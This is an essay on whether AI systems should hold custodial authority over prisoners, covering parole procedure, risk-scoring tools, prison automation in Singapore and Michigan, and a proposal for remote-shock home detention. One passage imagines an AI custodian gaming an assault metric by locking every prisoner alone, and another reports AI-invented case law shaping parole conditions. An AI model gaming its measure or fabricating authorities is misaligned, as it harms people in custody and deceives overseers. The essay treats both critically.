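# Whether AI systems should ever hold custodial authority over people

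## What custodial authority is and how it can be handed to a machine

Custodial authority is the power to detain people, set the conditions of their confinement, discipline them, or grant or refuse their release. Courts, prison officials, parole boards, immigration officers and psychiatrists all exercise some of it, mostly over people who never agreed to it and are not free to leave. Prison systems in several countries already use statistical scores to help decide how securely to hold prisoners and when to release them. In Louisiana, a score alone can keep a prisoner from getting a parole hearing.

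### Seven powers

Custodial authority is made up of several powers, which different people can hold. A judge who orders someone's detention normally has no say over which wing they sleep on, and the officer who chooses the wing can't release them.

| Power | What its holder decides | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Admit | Whether an institution may take the person in | A court, which issues the commitment order |
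| Hold | Whether the detention continues | A court or other independent reviewing body |
| Classify | How much restriction the person lives under | Prison staff |
| Discipline | Whether the person broke a prison rule, and the punishment | An authority named in law or regulation |
| Isolate | Whether to separate the person from other prisoners | Prison management, under independent review |
| Release | Whether the person leaves early, and on what conditions | A parole board, a court or, for many sentences, the statute itself |
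| Recall | Whether a released person goes back inside | Prison and probation authorities, with a parole board reviewing some cases |

International standards limit most of these powers. Under the Nelson Mandela Rules, the non-binding minimum standards for prisons that the United Nations adopted in 2015, no prison may receive anyone without a valid commitment order. Law or regulation must set out in advance what counts as a disciplinary offence, which punishments may follow and who may impose them. The Rules define solitary confinement as 22 hours or more a day without meaningful human contact, allow it only as a last resort, and prohibit it beyond 15 consecutive days.

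Prisoner classification gets less attention than it deserves because it looks like routine administration. Michigan sorts its general prison population into four security levels. A prisoner's level helps determine how freely they move, how closely staff watch them and whether they can take vocational or college courses (Cartwright, 2026, *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*). Prisoners kept out of courses by a high level will also have less to show a parole board. The state planned to start testing a new classification system that draws on continuously updated data at selected men's prisons on 1 December 2026.

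The same powers exist outside prisons. People awaiting trial make up roughly a fifth of those incarcerated in the United States, according to *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026). The United Nations' *Body of Principles for the Protection of All Persons* (1988) forbids holding them except on the written order of a judicial or similar authority. Administrative officials often start immigration detention without a criminal charge, but the Global Detention Project's *Migration-Related Detention and International Law* counts it among the forms of custody that the same principles cover, so a judicial or other authority must keep effective control of it. In compulsory psychiatric care, clinicians are the custodians. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers (2020) recommends that people too mentally ill for prison go to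 establishments designed for them, where they have a different custodian but still cannot leave.

### How a parole board decides

Parole is supervised release before the end of a prison sentence. In England and Wales, about 90 per cent of prisoners are released automatically by law partway through their sentence. The rest need the Parole Board's permission, and a serving member explains the procedure in the board's *What is Parole and how does it work?*. The justice secretary refers prisoners to the board when they become eligible, rather than prisoners applying themselves. The prison and probation service then assembles a dossier of hundreds or sometimes thousands of pages on the offence and the person's time in prison.

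A board member reads the dossier first and can order release, refuse it or call for an oral hearing. At a hearing, which can last from a couple of hours to a couple of days, a panel questions the prisoner, the officers who manage the case and often a psychologist. The panel considers whether the prisoner understands the offence, what progress they have made and how the authorities could manage any remaining risk outside prison. On the website of Russell Webster, a British commentator on crime and drugs policy, the board describes the legal test as solely a risk assessment of whether protecting the public requires that the prisoner stay confined. The panel gives its decision within 14 days.

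A released prisoner must follow licence conditions, such as keeping away from a victim or staying at an approved address, and can be recalled to prison for breaching them. The prisoner or the justice secretary can ask the Parole Board to reconsider a decision on the grounds that it is irrational, procedurally unfair or wrong in law. They can also ask it to set a decision aside when new information emerges. Decisions can then be challenged in court through judicial review.

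All this takes a lot of people. The updated edition of the Parole Board's *Our strategy for 2025-2028* (2025) reports 385 members and 8,835 oral hearings for 2025/26. The board also plans to try out new technology, but for administrative tasks. American boards vary more, and *The Future of Parole in America* (2017) found that most had adopted guidelines, decision instruments or risk assessment tools.

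### What authority is not

The parole procedure helps to distinguish authority from related functions, such as prediction. An estimate that 30 per cent of people like this prisoner will reoffend does not change anyone's legal position until someone acts on it.

Advice differs from authority in that its recipient may reject it. The English board has the authority to order a prisoner's release, and its decision is binding, subject to the challenges just described. But it can only recommend moving a prisoner to an open prison, which allows temporary release into the community, and the justice secretary can reject that recommendation.

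Record-keeping is different again, because a computer can keep a prison's files on admission dates, injuries, complaints and punishments without deciding anything. A program does more than keep records once it calculates something meant to steer a decision. Bliss, Butler and colleagues (2024) draw the same line in *Response to the National Institute of Justice's Request for Input*, a submission from American computing researchers to the US Justice Department's research arm. They do not count a spreadsheet as AI unless it produces a recommendation or a risk score.

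Guarding involves very little authority of this kind, because the officer who locks a cell is carrying out someone else's decision. The English board holds 96 per cent of its hearings online, so most of its members decide on a prisoner's liberty without entering the prison. A robot that patrolled a corridor would therefore raise fewer questions of custodial authority than a program that set release dates.

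### From Burgess's tables to present tools

A risk score is an estimate of how likely someone is to reoffend, abscond or be violent, based on data about past prisoners or defendants. In 1928 Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, published an early method for calculating one, drawn from a study of 3,000 men paroled in Illinois. The state's prisons began using it in 1933.

The arithmetic was simple enough to do by hand. Burgess took 21 factors, among them criminal record, work history and marital status, and checked how often past parolees with each characteristic had broken parole. A prisoner got one point for every characteristic whose holders had done better than average. If each x is 1 for a favourable factor and 0 otherwise, then:

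score = x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₁

Every factor counted equally. Burgess then grouped past parolees by score and calculated the share of each group that had violated parole. He called the result an experience table. The one at Joliet prison was based on 1,000 cases and had nine groups, with violation rates from 1.5 to 76 per cent.

In *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction*, Burgess (1936) considered a prisoner whose group in such a table had a 30 per cent violation rate. He wrote that it remains an open question whether this prisoner will be one of the 30 who violate parole or one of the 70 who do not. Board members therefore had to use their own judgment, because the figure fails in its purpose "if it is used too mechanically". Bliss and colleagues make the same point nearly ninety years later, arguing that a score gives the average for people with similar records and that the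 decision-maker still has to ask how this person differs from them.

Stevenson and Cox trace the tables to eugenic criminology, the belief that much crime comes from people with inborn defects whom the state should confine indefinitely. Burgess belonged to the American Eugenics Society, and his study sorted men by race or nationality and by "social types" such as the hobo and the ne'er-do-well. Stevenson and Cox do not think this origin condemns today's tools, and they are right, because people can keep using a method after rejecting its inventor's reasons for it. More troubling is their observation that nearly all of Burgess's data dated from around the time of sentencing, and that only the punishment record reflected a man's conduct in prison. A score based on such data can hardly register reform, which is much of what a parole board is supposed to look for.

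Illinois was the only state to use such an instrument until the 1960s. Prisons elsewhere relied on staff judgment at intake to decide who was dangerous, and the Congressional Research Service (2015) dates their move to statistical tools to the 1970s. England and Wales adopted a parole score in 1976. The US Bureau of Justice Assistance's *History of Risk Assessment* divides assessment methods into four generations: professional judgment, scores like Burgess's that use fixed facts, scores that also include things a person can change, and tools that also plan and monitor the person's treatment.

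OASys, which prisons and probation services in England and Wales have used since 2001, belongs to the later kind. Hamilton and Ugwudike (2023) describe how it works in *A 'black box' AI system has been influencing criminal justice decisions*. A probation officer interviews the person and fills in twelve sections, two on the offence and criminal history and ten on matters such as housing, drinking and attitudes. This takes a good deal of judgment, since the officer must decide whether someone's lodgings are "suitable" or whether they act on impulse. Algorithms then weight the entries and sort the person into a band from low to very high risk. The results can be awkward to use. One person may be rated high risk for reoffending in general, medium for violence and low for sexual offences, and judges have no specific guidance on what sentence should follow.

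### Formulas and language models

Burgess's table and OASys turn a fixed list of facts into numbers. A language model, an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and produces written answers, could read the whole parole dossier, including witness statements, and write a decision with reasons. No scoring formula can do that, and it will appeal to a body that has to justify itself to prisoners and courts.

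The reasons a language model gives may be false, and they are hard to check against the process that produced them. Anyone with Burgess's table could find a mistake in a prisoner's score by hand. Bliss and colleagues point out that publishing a language model's internal numbers would not explain how it reached an answer.

Tasmania's parole board barred Susan Neill-Fraser, on parole after 13 years in prison for murder, from publicly asserting her innocence. A breach could have sent her back to prison for the seven years left on her sentence. The board relied partly on a document in which its secretary cited earlier legal decisions. SmarterArticles' *Fake Case Law, Real Gag* (2026) reports that those decisions did not exist. The state accepted that AI had probably invented them, and the Supreme Court of Tasmania declared the parole conditions invalid. A points formula could not have made up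 a precedent, though it might have misjudged the risk she posed. The board formally kept its authority and imposed the conditions itself, but it based them partly on text that nobody had checked.

### Four degrees of delegation

How much authority a machine holds depends on what happens after it produces its output. There are four degrees:

1. With an advisory score, a human decides and may ignore the machine. English courts use OASys this way when they pass sentence.
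2. With an automatic bar, a score alone shuts a person out of consideration, as in Louisiana, where a 2024 law confines parole eligibility to prisoners whom a scoring tool called TIGER rates low risk.
3. With a binding decision, the output settles the matter and no human has to approve it. Kentucky's courts adopted something close to this in the 2010s, for release only, when they let pretrial staff free some people charged with minor misdemeanours on a low enough score without a judge looking at the case.
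4. With a binding decision and physical enforcement, the machine also carries the decision out, as in one academic proposal for home detention in which a computer would watch the prisoner and could deliver an electric shock remotely.

An AI system at either of the last two degrees is an AI custodian, meaning its custodial decisions don't need human approval to take effect.

A tool can move from one degree to the next without any new technology. Louisiana State University, whose researchers helped to build TIGER, described it as one of the things that inform parole decisions about "who should (or shouldn't) be released" (LSU, 2021). The legislature later passed a law that turned this guide into a bar to parole. The shift can also happen without a change in the law. Former board members told the news organisation ProPublica that even before 2024, when the score was still officially advisory,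 some of their colleagues refused parole to anyone with a moderate or high score.

### The question, stated exactly

Seven powers and four degrees make 28 possible arrangements, so "should AI run prisons?" is too broad a question to answer. It is more useful to ask which custodial powers a state may hand to an AI system, to which degree, and under which conditions. It also matters whether the system can only let people out, as in Kentucky, or only keep them in, because errors in the first case endanger the public and errors in the second harm the prisoner.

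This section defines four of the possible conditions. Discretion is the freedom the rules give a decision-maker to choose among several lawful outcomes. Mercy means imposing less hardship on a person than the rules allow or the person deserves, out of concern for them, when they have no right to leniency. An appeal lets the person affected have a decision re-examined, and changed if necessary, by someone independent of whoever made it. Corrigibility is a system's disposition to accept correction, override and shutdown from those entitled to order them.

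All of these depend on alignment, or whether a system pursues what it should. Alignment matters wherever people use AI, but most people can stop using a system that serves them badly. A customer who gets nowhere with a bank's chatbot, for example, can change banks. A prisoner depends on the custodian for food, light and human company, and may have to send any complaint through the institution it concerns. The Nelson Mandela Rules require a daily opportunity to complain, confidential talks with outside inspectors and protection from retaliation, which prisoners need largely because they cannot leave.

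Suppose a prison gave an AI custodian the power to classify and isolate prisoners, and judged it by the number of assaults. The surest way to reduce assaults would be to keep every prisoner alone in a cell for 22 hours a day. The number would fall, but only the prisoners locked in their cells would be in a position to notice what was wrong with the figures.

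## Automated control of daily life in confinement

Prison services have mostly bought automation piecemeal, such as a camera system or a self-service kiosk, and an officer usually still decides how to respond to an alarm. *The Carceral Automaton* (McKay, 2022) identifies two strands of technology in these "smart prisons". Some devices help the authorities watch and control people, some give prisoners something they want, such as a tablet for calling home, and many do both.

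### Counting and tracking

Singapore's prison service launched a strategy called Prisons Without Guards in 2017. Soh Wai Wah, the commissioner who promoted the idea, meant it to be provocative. He told GovInsider, in *Singapore wants a prison without guards*, that he did not plan to cut staff and wanted officers to spend their time on rehabilitation instead of patrols. McKay, drawing on press reports from 2018, describes the aim as employing fewer officers. Both accounts could be true. Singapore's workforce is shrinking, as the prison official Dominic Fernandez explains in Justice Trends' *Technology Implementation Case*, and a service can keep all its present officers while planning to employ fewer later because it will not be able to recruit enough.

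Officers have to repeat headcounts several times a day. Singapore tested facial-recognition cameras in cells to speed them up, according to Prison Insider's *How Changi Prison is taking to video analytics and facial recognition*. Prisoners also got wrist tags with a short-range radio chip. Mothership's *Changi Prison has new tech able to detect fights in cells* (2018) describes the tag as a digital wallet that holds a weekly allowance for food and daily necessities. The tag also logs attendance at counselling and rehabilitation sessions, which officers used to type into spreadsheets. Releasing authorities give such sessions a lot of weight, so it matters that a prisoner whose tag fails to register is recorded as absent.

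Other countries use radio tags to track prisoners inside the building. A chip in a tamper-resistant bracelet or anklet identifies the wearer to the prison's system, which can confirm headcounts, check whether people are keeping to their daily schedule and flag anyone who enters a forbidden zone. McKay describes a Dutch jail where the bracelets also operate the doors, and Japanese prisons where tagged prisoners walk about without an escort. This gives prisoners more freedom, but it also keeps them under constant surveillance.

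The little evidence McKay could cite suggests that tracking has not done much to prevent violence. A 2011 American study by Halberstadt and La Vigne found that radio tags did not deter misconduct, particularly sexual violence. This isn't very surprising, since a tag can show that two people were in the same cell at the same time but not what happened between them.

### Detecting fights on video

Singapore responded to that problem with AVATAR, a video system that analyses footage from cameras in the cells. Fernandez explains that it measures how often and how intensely prisoners move within a set area and period. When the movement looks abnormal, the system alerts officers in a control centre, who check for trouble. In *New tech system to detect prison fights, multi-use wrist tags for inmates*, Mokhtar describes the trigger as "high intensity, erratic motions" and says the system is meant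 to get officers to a cell before an argument becomes a brawl.

Aggression is hard to define in terms a computer can measure. Benjamin Lee, an official at Singapore's home affairs ministry, told Prison Insider that his team tried to define it as chaotic motion with many points of interaction. That definition would include play-fighting but miss a quiet threat from the next bunk, which may do more to make a prisoner's life miserable. When the service tested AVATAR in a single cell, the system detected real fights but also raised false alarms.

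A false alarm at that stage took up some of an officer's time, since an officer had to look before anybody acted. The system has since been extended beyond the single cell. Chan's *Recognising Excellence (Part 1)* profiles a member of the team that put AVATAR into operation and describes AVATAR as removing the need for continuous human monitoring of camera footage. Video analytics also help officers at the newer Selarang Park Complex detect fights and self-harm (Tang, 2025, *Mums Making Science and Tech Look Easy*). The technology was still not fully in place at the time of the Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Safeguards to Prevent Assault Cases*.

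It is hard to say whether any of this has reduced violence. Fernandez gives no accuracy figure for AVATAR. He reports that Singapore's prison population fell from around 17,000 to 10,000 and that reoffending within two years fell from around 40 per cent to 20.4 per cent in 2022. But he dates the start of that improvement to the early 2000s, long before Prisons Without Guards, so automation can't explain much of it. Assaults rose from 54.4 per 10,000 prisoners in 2024 to 76.7 in 2025, an increase of about 41 per cent. The prison service attributes part of the rise to larger numbers of young offenders and people on remand. Better cameras may also have revealed fights that officers would once have missed. Singapore's figures therefore don't prove that video detection works or that it has failed.

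Yancheng Prison in China had a more ambitious system, which McKay describes as a network of cameras and sensors connected to an AI "brain" that could track every prisoner continuously. Because it followed each person rather than monitoring for particular events, as AVATAR does, it built up a record of everyone, including people who never caused trouble. McKay does not say who received its alerts or what effect it had on violence or escapes. Her source dates from 2019, so the prison's current arrangements are unknown.

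Continuous tracking can harm prisoners even if every alert is accurate. Unlike people outside prison, they cannot go home to get away from cameras. McKay cites a 2015 warning from two campaigning organisations, Penal Reform International and the Association for the Prevention of Torture, that permanent and indiscriminate surveillance can lead prisoners to suppress their identities and lose touch with them.

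### Robots on patrol

South Korea tested robot wardens in the early 2010s. They carried three-dimensional cameras, and their software looked for irregular or inappropriate behaviour. The robots patrolled by themselves while an officer supervised remotely, and they could not restrain anyone. Hong Kong ran its own trial around 2019, as part of a wider plan for smart prisons that also included facial recognition, video analytics and tracking wristbands. McKay, who describes both trials, reports no measured results from either. Her sources date from 2011 and 2012 for South Korea and 2019 for Hong Kong, so they are too old to establish what either place runs today.

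Singapore's newest prison robot, PROTECT, weighs 510 kilograms, stands 157 centimetres tall and can use force. In *Robots to be deployed to stop fights in Singapore prisons*, Mujibah (2026) reports watching officers demonstrate it at Changi Prison in September. Two officers played fighting prisoners, and the robot, under remote control, barrelled through a plastic chair, stopped and sprayed them with water. In a real incident, it would order the prisoners to move and then pepper-spray those who did not comply, for about 20 seconds and from up to five metres away, while officers were on their way. It would also send live video and sound to the control centre.

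The prison service planned a three-month trial from October 2026, with one robot in each of three prisons that it declined to name. *Robot trials in prison* (Khattar, 2026) introduced the robot, PROTECT, as a first responder that could also help supervise prisoners. For now it depends heavily on people. The service told Mujibah that the robot could not yet detect an incident and act on it by itself, and that it used AI to recognise humans and avoid obstacles.

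The prison already has the parts of an autonomous system. AVATAR detects fights and PROTECT can spray people, and only an officer connects the two. If the service linked them directly, it would have an AI custodian that enforced its own decisions. If an attacker pinned a prisoner to the floor, the robot would order both of them to move, and the rule about non-compliant prisoners would then apply to the victim, who couldn't move and needed help. An officer on the spot or watching a screen would have some chance of seeing this. The service rightly promises that officers will stay "at the centre of prison operations and decision-making", but a prison short of staff will be under constant pressure to weaken that promise.

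### Calls, kiosks and privileges

Prison authorities have long listened to prisoners' calls, and software lets them monitor far more. A program can turn speech into text and search it for suspicious words, or it can analyse the voice itself. The Dutch jail with the bracelets has tried voice analysis, using emotion-recognition software that McKay says can monitor prisoners' conversations and conflicts. She gives no figures on how well it works. The software could misread prisoners, who have many ordinary reasons to sound angry or frightened on the phone, such as a divorce or a sick child.

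Conversations with lawyers need stronger protection, since a prisoner who suspects that someone is listening may hold back the facts a defence depends on. McKay's earlier research supports the argument that video links between prisoners and their lawyers can undermine confidentiality, even without software that analyses what is said.

Daily requests are easier to automate. Prisoners in Singapore can use a kiosk to make administrative requests and redeem privileges. They also use shared tablets for electronic letters, study notes and a personal plan for life after release, which officers follow up on. Finland has tried similar devices in its Smart Prison Project. An evaluation by Lindström and Puolakka, cited by McKay, suggested that the devices could build prisoners' autonomy and self-esteem at a reasonable cost. In England and Wales, researchers found that phones in cells reduced tension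 over shared phones on the wing.

These are the strongest results for any prison technology McKay covers, and they come from equipment that gives prisoners more control over their day. The same equipment also gives the prison more control over them. McKay cites research showing that the threat of losing a device makes people behave better. As more of a prisoner's life moves onto the tablet, losing it becomes a heavier punishment than losing a radio, because the prisoner may miss lessons and letters from home and not just some music.

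A kiosk that grants a privilege under a rule written by officers exercises no authority of its own. But software that suspended a tablet whenever a camera flagged its user for fighting would be imposing a disciplinary punishment, and the Nelson Mandela Rules require that law or regulation name the authority that may impose one.

### Michigan's classification pilot

Software comes closest to real custodial authority in security classification, because a change of level alters almost everything about a prisoner's day. Michigan, which holds about 32,000 people, began its pilot on 1 December 2026, as planned. Level 1 offers the most privileges and Level 5 the fewest. Administrative segregation, beyond Level 5, is the most restrictive classification.

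Michigan has a problem with prison violence. Assaults on prison employees rose from 299 in 2024 to 355 in 2025, and assaults on prisoners rose from 481 to 527 (CBS News, 2026). The president of the officers' union wanted the state to change how it classified and housed people. In March 2026 the corrections department announced a broad programme of training, technology and recruitment, which includes the new classification system (Michigan Department of Corrections, *MDOC Launches 'Safe Prisons Initiative' to Improve Safety and Security*, 2026).

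The department developed the system with Recidiviz, a nonprofit technology organisation that works with criminal justice agencies in 19 states. Until now staff have reviewed prisoners' levels using information collected on a schedule. The new system's data is updated continuously, so a prisoner's level could change soon after their behaviour does. Recidiviz denies that the tool uses AI to classify anyone, although early headlines called it AI, and *Is AI deciding who's dangerous in Michigan prisons?* (Knutsson, 2026) describes it as a rules-based algorithm. If so, it is more like Burgess's parole tables than a language model and should be easier to check, though a prisoner it places at Level 5 faces the same restrictions either way.

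The department's main claim in its press release, reproduced in WHMI's *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*, is that the system will improve its ability to predict prisoners' risk of future violence by approximately 30 per cent. Cartwright noted in Newsweek that the department did not explain how it arrived at this number.

A 30 per cent improvement in predicting prison assaults means very little without an explanation of what was measured. Suppose that 100 prisoners will assault someone next year, and the old system puts 40 of them in its highest-risk group. The new system might put 52 of them there, or 70 if the department was counting in percentage points. Or it might identify the same 40 while wrongly flagging fewer harmless people. This last change would free many prisoners from unnecessary restrictions, while the first two might not lift restrictions for anyone.

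By the time the pilot started, the claim had also shifted from predicting violence to reducing it. Daily Press' *State launches new prisoner classification system, goal to reduce inmate violence* (2026), published on 7 December, gives the goal as reducing the risk of future violence by 30 per cent. Better prediction achieves that only if staff act on it and what they do works. Moving a man to a stricter level might prevent an assault, or it might put him among more violent prisoners and remove him from the college course that was keeping him out of trouble. The article, written six days after the launch, contains no results.

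Cartwright also found no statement on whether staff could override the system. *Dynamic Classification*, Recidiviz's general product description, partly answers this question. It describes software that follows each state's own classification rules and does the paperwork once a staff member has decided that a prisoner's status should change. Staff can depart from the score and record their reasons, and managers can see how often this happens. But the description doesn't mention Michigan, and a state can set its own rules. Recidiviz presents the monitoring of overrides as a way to find out where the scoring model is going wrong, which is sensible, but an officer who knows that managers are looking at override rates may decide that it is safer to agree with the computer.

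Hakim Crampton, of the advocacy group Citizens for Prison Reform, told Daily Press about a young man whom Michigan had kept in prison past his earned release date. He was refused parole because the prison had classified him as part of a gang. When officials reviewed his case, they found that he had had nothing to do with the gang for years. They removed the label, and he joined a programme and went home. The parole board formally held the power to release him, but the classification had determined the outcome.

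Supporters of the pilot could fairly cite this story, because a system that reviews people continuously ought to find outdated labels sooner than an annual review would. But it can do so only if the data are updated. If a man's file still wrongly lists him as a gang member, reviewing it more often will only repeat the mistake, so someone still has to find out whether the label is true.

### Prison at home, with a computer as guard

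The fullest proposal for machine custody would do away with most prisons. Bagaric, Hunter and Wolf (2018), in *Technological Incarceration and the End of the Prison Crisis*, start from the roughly $80 billion a year that the United States spends on imprisoning more than two million people. They propose to confine most of these people outside prison and watch over them with three connected systems:

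1. An electronic ankle bracelet tracks the offender's location and checks that they stay within the permitted area.
2. Sensors on the body let computers monitor the offender remotely for unlawful or suspicious activity.
3. A conducted energy device, the kind of weapon that includes the Taser, immobilises an offender who tries to escape or commits another crime. It works by remote control.

The paper argues that these systems together could allow more than 95 per cent of American prisons to close. Conventional prisons would hold only people who had committed capital offences or equivalent crimes, or who had tried to escape from technological custody.

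Bagaric and colleagues call their scheme "normatively superior" to prison, and argue that it can achieve every proper aim of imprisonment, including proportionate punishment and the protection of the public. The human-rights case rests on a comparison with prison, and is stronger than it first sounds. A court sentences someone only to lose their liberty, but if it sends them to a violent prison, being beaten up by a cellmate is a foreseeable result. Confinement at home would take away their liberty while avoiding much of the other harm of prison. Anyone who finds remote electric shocks barbaric should at least ask whether a prisoner would choose the scheme over prison.

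Still, the comparison assumes that the alternative to the scheme is prison. Because the scheme would cost a fraction of what prison does, governments could afford to put many more people under it, including people who would otherwise have received a fine or ordinary probation. For them, the scheme would be much harsher. The sensors would also affect the partners and children who live with a monitored person, though they have committed no crime.

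The electric shocks have drawn the sharpest objections. McKay calls the suggestion controversial, and the Nelson Mandela Rules forbid instruments of restraint that are inherently painful or degrading. Defenders could reply that police already use such weapons and that this one would fire only at someone escaping or committing a crime, but that defense holds only if the computer correctly identifies escapes and crimes.

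A woman serving her sentence at home might see her child fall in the kitchen, shout, and run to grab the child. Her sensors register a racing heart and sudden violent movement, and the computer classifies this as an assault. In Singapore's control centre, an officer would then look at a screen. If no officer has to look, the device shocks her. She loses control of her muscles and falls, perhaps onto the child or against the stove. She gets no warning before the shock, so she has no chance to explain.

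An error about location could do more lasting damage. Suppose the bracelet loses its signal and reports her outside the permitted area. The system shocks her for trying to escape, and the scheme sends people who try to escape to a conventional prison. The main evidence against her would be the same false reading that set off the shock. Even a very reliable system would produce many false alarms. If 10,000 people wore the devices and each device gave one false alarm a year, the system would wrongly shock someone about 27 times a day.

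Having an officer confirm each alarm would prevent some of this. But an escape or an assault can be over in seconds, and the officer would need time to find out what was going on. The scheme's designers would have to choose between acting fast enough to stop crimes and giving the officer enough time to catch mistakes. The choice is much easier with an ordinary ankle monitor, because a false alarm leads to a phone call or a visit, and either can be put right.

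### What happened when visitors stopped coming

Technological incarceration would leave people with their families, but automation inside prisons could separate them further. The COVID-19 pandemic gave some idea of how that would feel. In March 2020, Australian prisons suspended visits and offered phone calls, video links and email instead. McKay read later court decisions in which judges had to consider how these conditions affected bail and sentencing.

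The judges did not regard video calls as a substitute for visits. In *R v Razzaghipour*, one judge described a video call as having "diminished quality and value". In another case, a man on remand said his video visits were shorter and less comforting than his previous visits. A judge granted conditional bail to an accused who was legally a child at the time of the alleged offence, after noting that he could no longer see his family every week and that physical separation can be more acute for the young.

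Small practical obstacles made the isolation worse. A prisoner named Wyka had usually seen her father for about two hours a week. He had no landline, so she had to call his mobile phone, and the cost limited how long they could talk. Her treatment programme had also stopped. She felt isolated and depressed and stayed in her cell for most of the day. Access to lawyers suffered too, and in one case counsel told the court that arranging a legal meeting by video took a week.

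Several judges treated the loss of visits as an extra hardship to weigh in sentencing. A forensic psychiatrist, Dr Ellis, warned in a report that lockdowns and fewer face-to-face mental health staff could bring on new mental disorders and worsen existing ones. McKay sees all this as a warning about a future in which technology completely replaces human contact.

The decisions support a narrow but important conclusion, that prisoners lose something when a prison replaces a visit with a video call, and that judges who looked closely at their circumstances recognised the loss. For prisoners whose families live too far away to visit, however, video calls are a gain. The cases don't fully support the broader claim, because prisoners seeking bail or a shorter sentence had every reason to stress their suffering, and the judges were deciding individual cases without measuring anyone's health before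 and after. Besides losing visits, many prisoners spent longer locked in their cells, had their courses cancelled and were frightened of catching the virus. Officers were also still present in the prisons.

Replacing officers with automated systems could have legal consequences, because whether a prisoner is in solitary confinement under the Nelson Mandela Rules depends on how much meaningful human contact they have. An officer may be the only person who ever stops to talk to someone held in segregation. If the prison replaces that officer's rounds with a food hatch, a camera and a kiosk, the prisoner could end up in solitary confinement without anybody having ordered it.

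### Whether machines make prison safer

The best reason to automate is that prisons are often violent. England and Wales recorded 34,425 assaults in prison in the year to March 2019, including 10,311 on staff. In the United States, assaults on staff rose by 77 per cent between 2019 and 2024, according to figures Michigan cites. A robot that reaches a fight before officers do may spare one of them an injury, and a camera that detects self-harm at night may save a life.

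Protecting staff does not necessarily protect prisoners, however. About seven in ten of the assaults in England and Wales were on someone other than staff, and keeping officers at a distance does nothing for those victims unless help still arrives quickly. It could even make violence worse. McKay cites research by Trammell, Rundle and Borrego suggesting that high-tech prisons can deepen isolation and reduce mutual respect, and that the resulting frustration leads to anger and violence.

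Machines might also reduce abuse by staff, which many prisoners fear as much as they fear each other. The most convincing example comes from Japan, where some prisons have replaced strip searches for drugs with a full-body scanner and a trace detector like those used in airports. McKay cites a study by Leighton suggesting that such changes have reduced hostility and improved relations between staff and prisoners. The machines replace only the degrading search, and officers still handle all other dealings with prisoners.

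Cameras could give prisoners who complain of a beating evidence beyond their own word. Officers' body-worn cameras already make it easier to collect evidence when staff use force. But the prison usually controls the recordings, and if an officer can switch the camera off or the prisoner's lawyer can't obtain the footage, it will mostly produce evidence against prisoners.

Much depends on how officers use the time that machines save. Soh planned for them to spend it on rehabilitation. If they did, an automated prison could offer more human contact than an ordinary one where staff spend their shifts counting heads and filling in spreadsheets. Fernandez likewise writes that better cameras let Singapore move officers to more critical work, but he doesn't say how many hours this freed or how many of those hours officers spent with prisoners.

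## Predicting reoffending as a reason to hold someone

Courts and parole boards often hold people because of what they might do later. Statisticians have offered to forecast this for them since Burgess drew up his parole prediction tables, and it is the task where the evidence that machines outperform people is strongest. An AI custodian with power over release would therefore probably base its decisions to hold people on risk scores.

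### How a score is built

The Dutch probation service adopted a tool called OxRec in 2018 and used it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. The formula is public, and the Dutch justice inspectorate explains it in its 2026 investigation, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"). Like any risk score, OxRec depends on four choices.

Whoever builds or tests a prediction tool has to decide what counts as reoffending. OxRec estimates the chance that a person will commit any new offence, or a violent one, within one or two years. According to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), the makers of COMPAS, an American tool, originally aimed to predict a new offence within two years, while ProPublica mostly counted new arrests when it tested the tool. RisCanvi, used in Catalan prisons since 2009, counts a person as a reoffender only if they receive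 a new prison sentence and start serving it within five years of release. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, object to using arrests because an arrest is not a conviction and police arrest some groups more often than others. But returns to prison can mislead too, since slow courts sometimes send people back for crimes they committed before their first term.

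OxRec uses 13 inputs, including age, sex, past violence, education, income, drug misuse and a score for the person's neighbourhood. RisCanvi uses 43, of which 20 are fixed and 23 can change.

The developers then have to give each input a weight. Burgess counted every factor equally, but OxRec's developers at Oxford University took the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners and calculated how strongly each characteristic went with reoffending. If x is a person's value on each input and w its weight, then:

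score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₃x₁₃

For violent reoffending, being a woman takes 1.364 off the total and misusing drugs adds 0.4117. A further formula turns the total into a percentage.

The last choice is where to set the cut-offs. OxRec rates a person's risk of any reoffending as low below 30 per cent, medium from 30 to 50 and high above 50. For violent reoffending the cut-offs are 10 and 30 per cent, so a 35 per cent chance of any offence is a medium risk, while a 35 per cent chance of a violent one is high. That seems reasonable, but it is a judgement about how much violence matters, which Swedish data alone could not settle.

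### A thousand applicants

Suppose that 1,000 prisoners apply for parole and that 200 of them would reoffend if released. A tool correctly classifies 70 per cent of those who would reoffend and 70 per cent of those who would not. It flags 140 of the 200 and misses the other 60. It clears 560 of the remaining 800 and flags 240. A board that followed the tool would refuse parole to 380 people, and 240 of them would be false positives, meaning people who would not have reoffended.

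Because harmless applicants outnumber the others by four to one, a tool that is right 70 per cent of the time is wrong about 63 per cent of the people it would keep in prison. Out of 100 applicants, it would keep 38 in prison, made up of 14 of the 20 who would reoffend and 24 of the 80 who would not.

Moving the cut-off changes who bears the errors. Here is how the same tool might perform at three settings:

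| Cut-off | Reoffenders flagged (of 200) | Others flagged (of 800) | Reoffenders missed | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 80 | 120 | 50% |
| Middle | 140 | 240 | 60 | 37% |
| Low | 180 | 480 | 20 | 27% |

Raising the cut-off from middle to high frees another 160 harmless people and 60 who will reoffend. Lowering it from middle to low stops 40 more reoffenders but keeps another 240 harmless people in prison, six for every reoffender stopped.

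One way to choose a cut-off is to compare harms. Let p be the chance that someone will reoffend, H the harm their crime would do and D the harm of holding them. Holding them does more good than harm only if p × H is greater than D, so the cut-off should be at p = D/H. Someone who thinks another year in prison is a quarter as bad as the crime it might prevent should set the cut-off at 25 per cent. A tool can estimate p, but people have to decide how a year in prison compares with a burglary or a stabbing, and whoever sets the cut-off makes that judgement, even if unknowingly.

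### Two kinds of fairness and the COMPAS dispute

A risk score is calibrated if people reoffend at the rate it predicts. Of 100 people with a predicted risk of 20 per cent, about 20 should reoffend. Calibration conflicts with equal treatment of different groups, though both seem obvious things to ask for.

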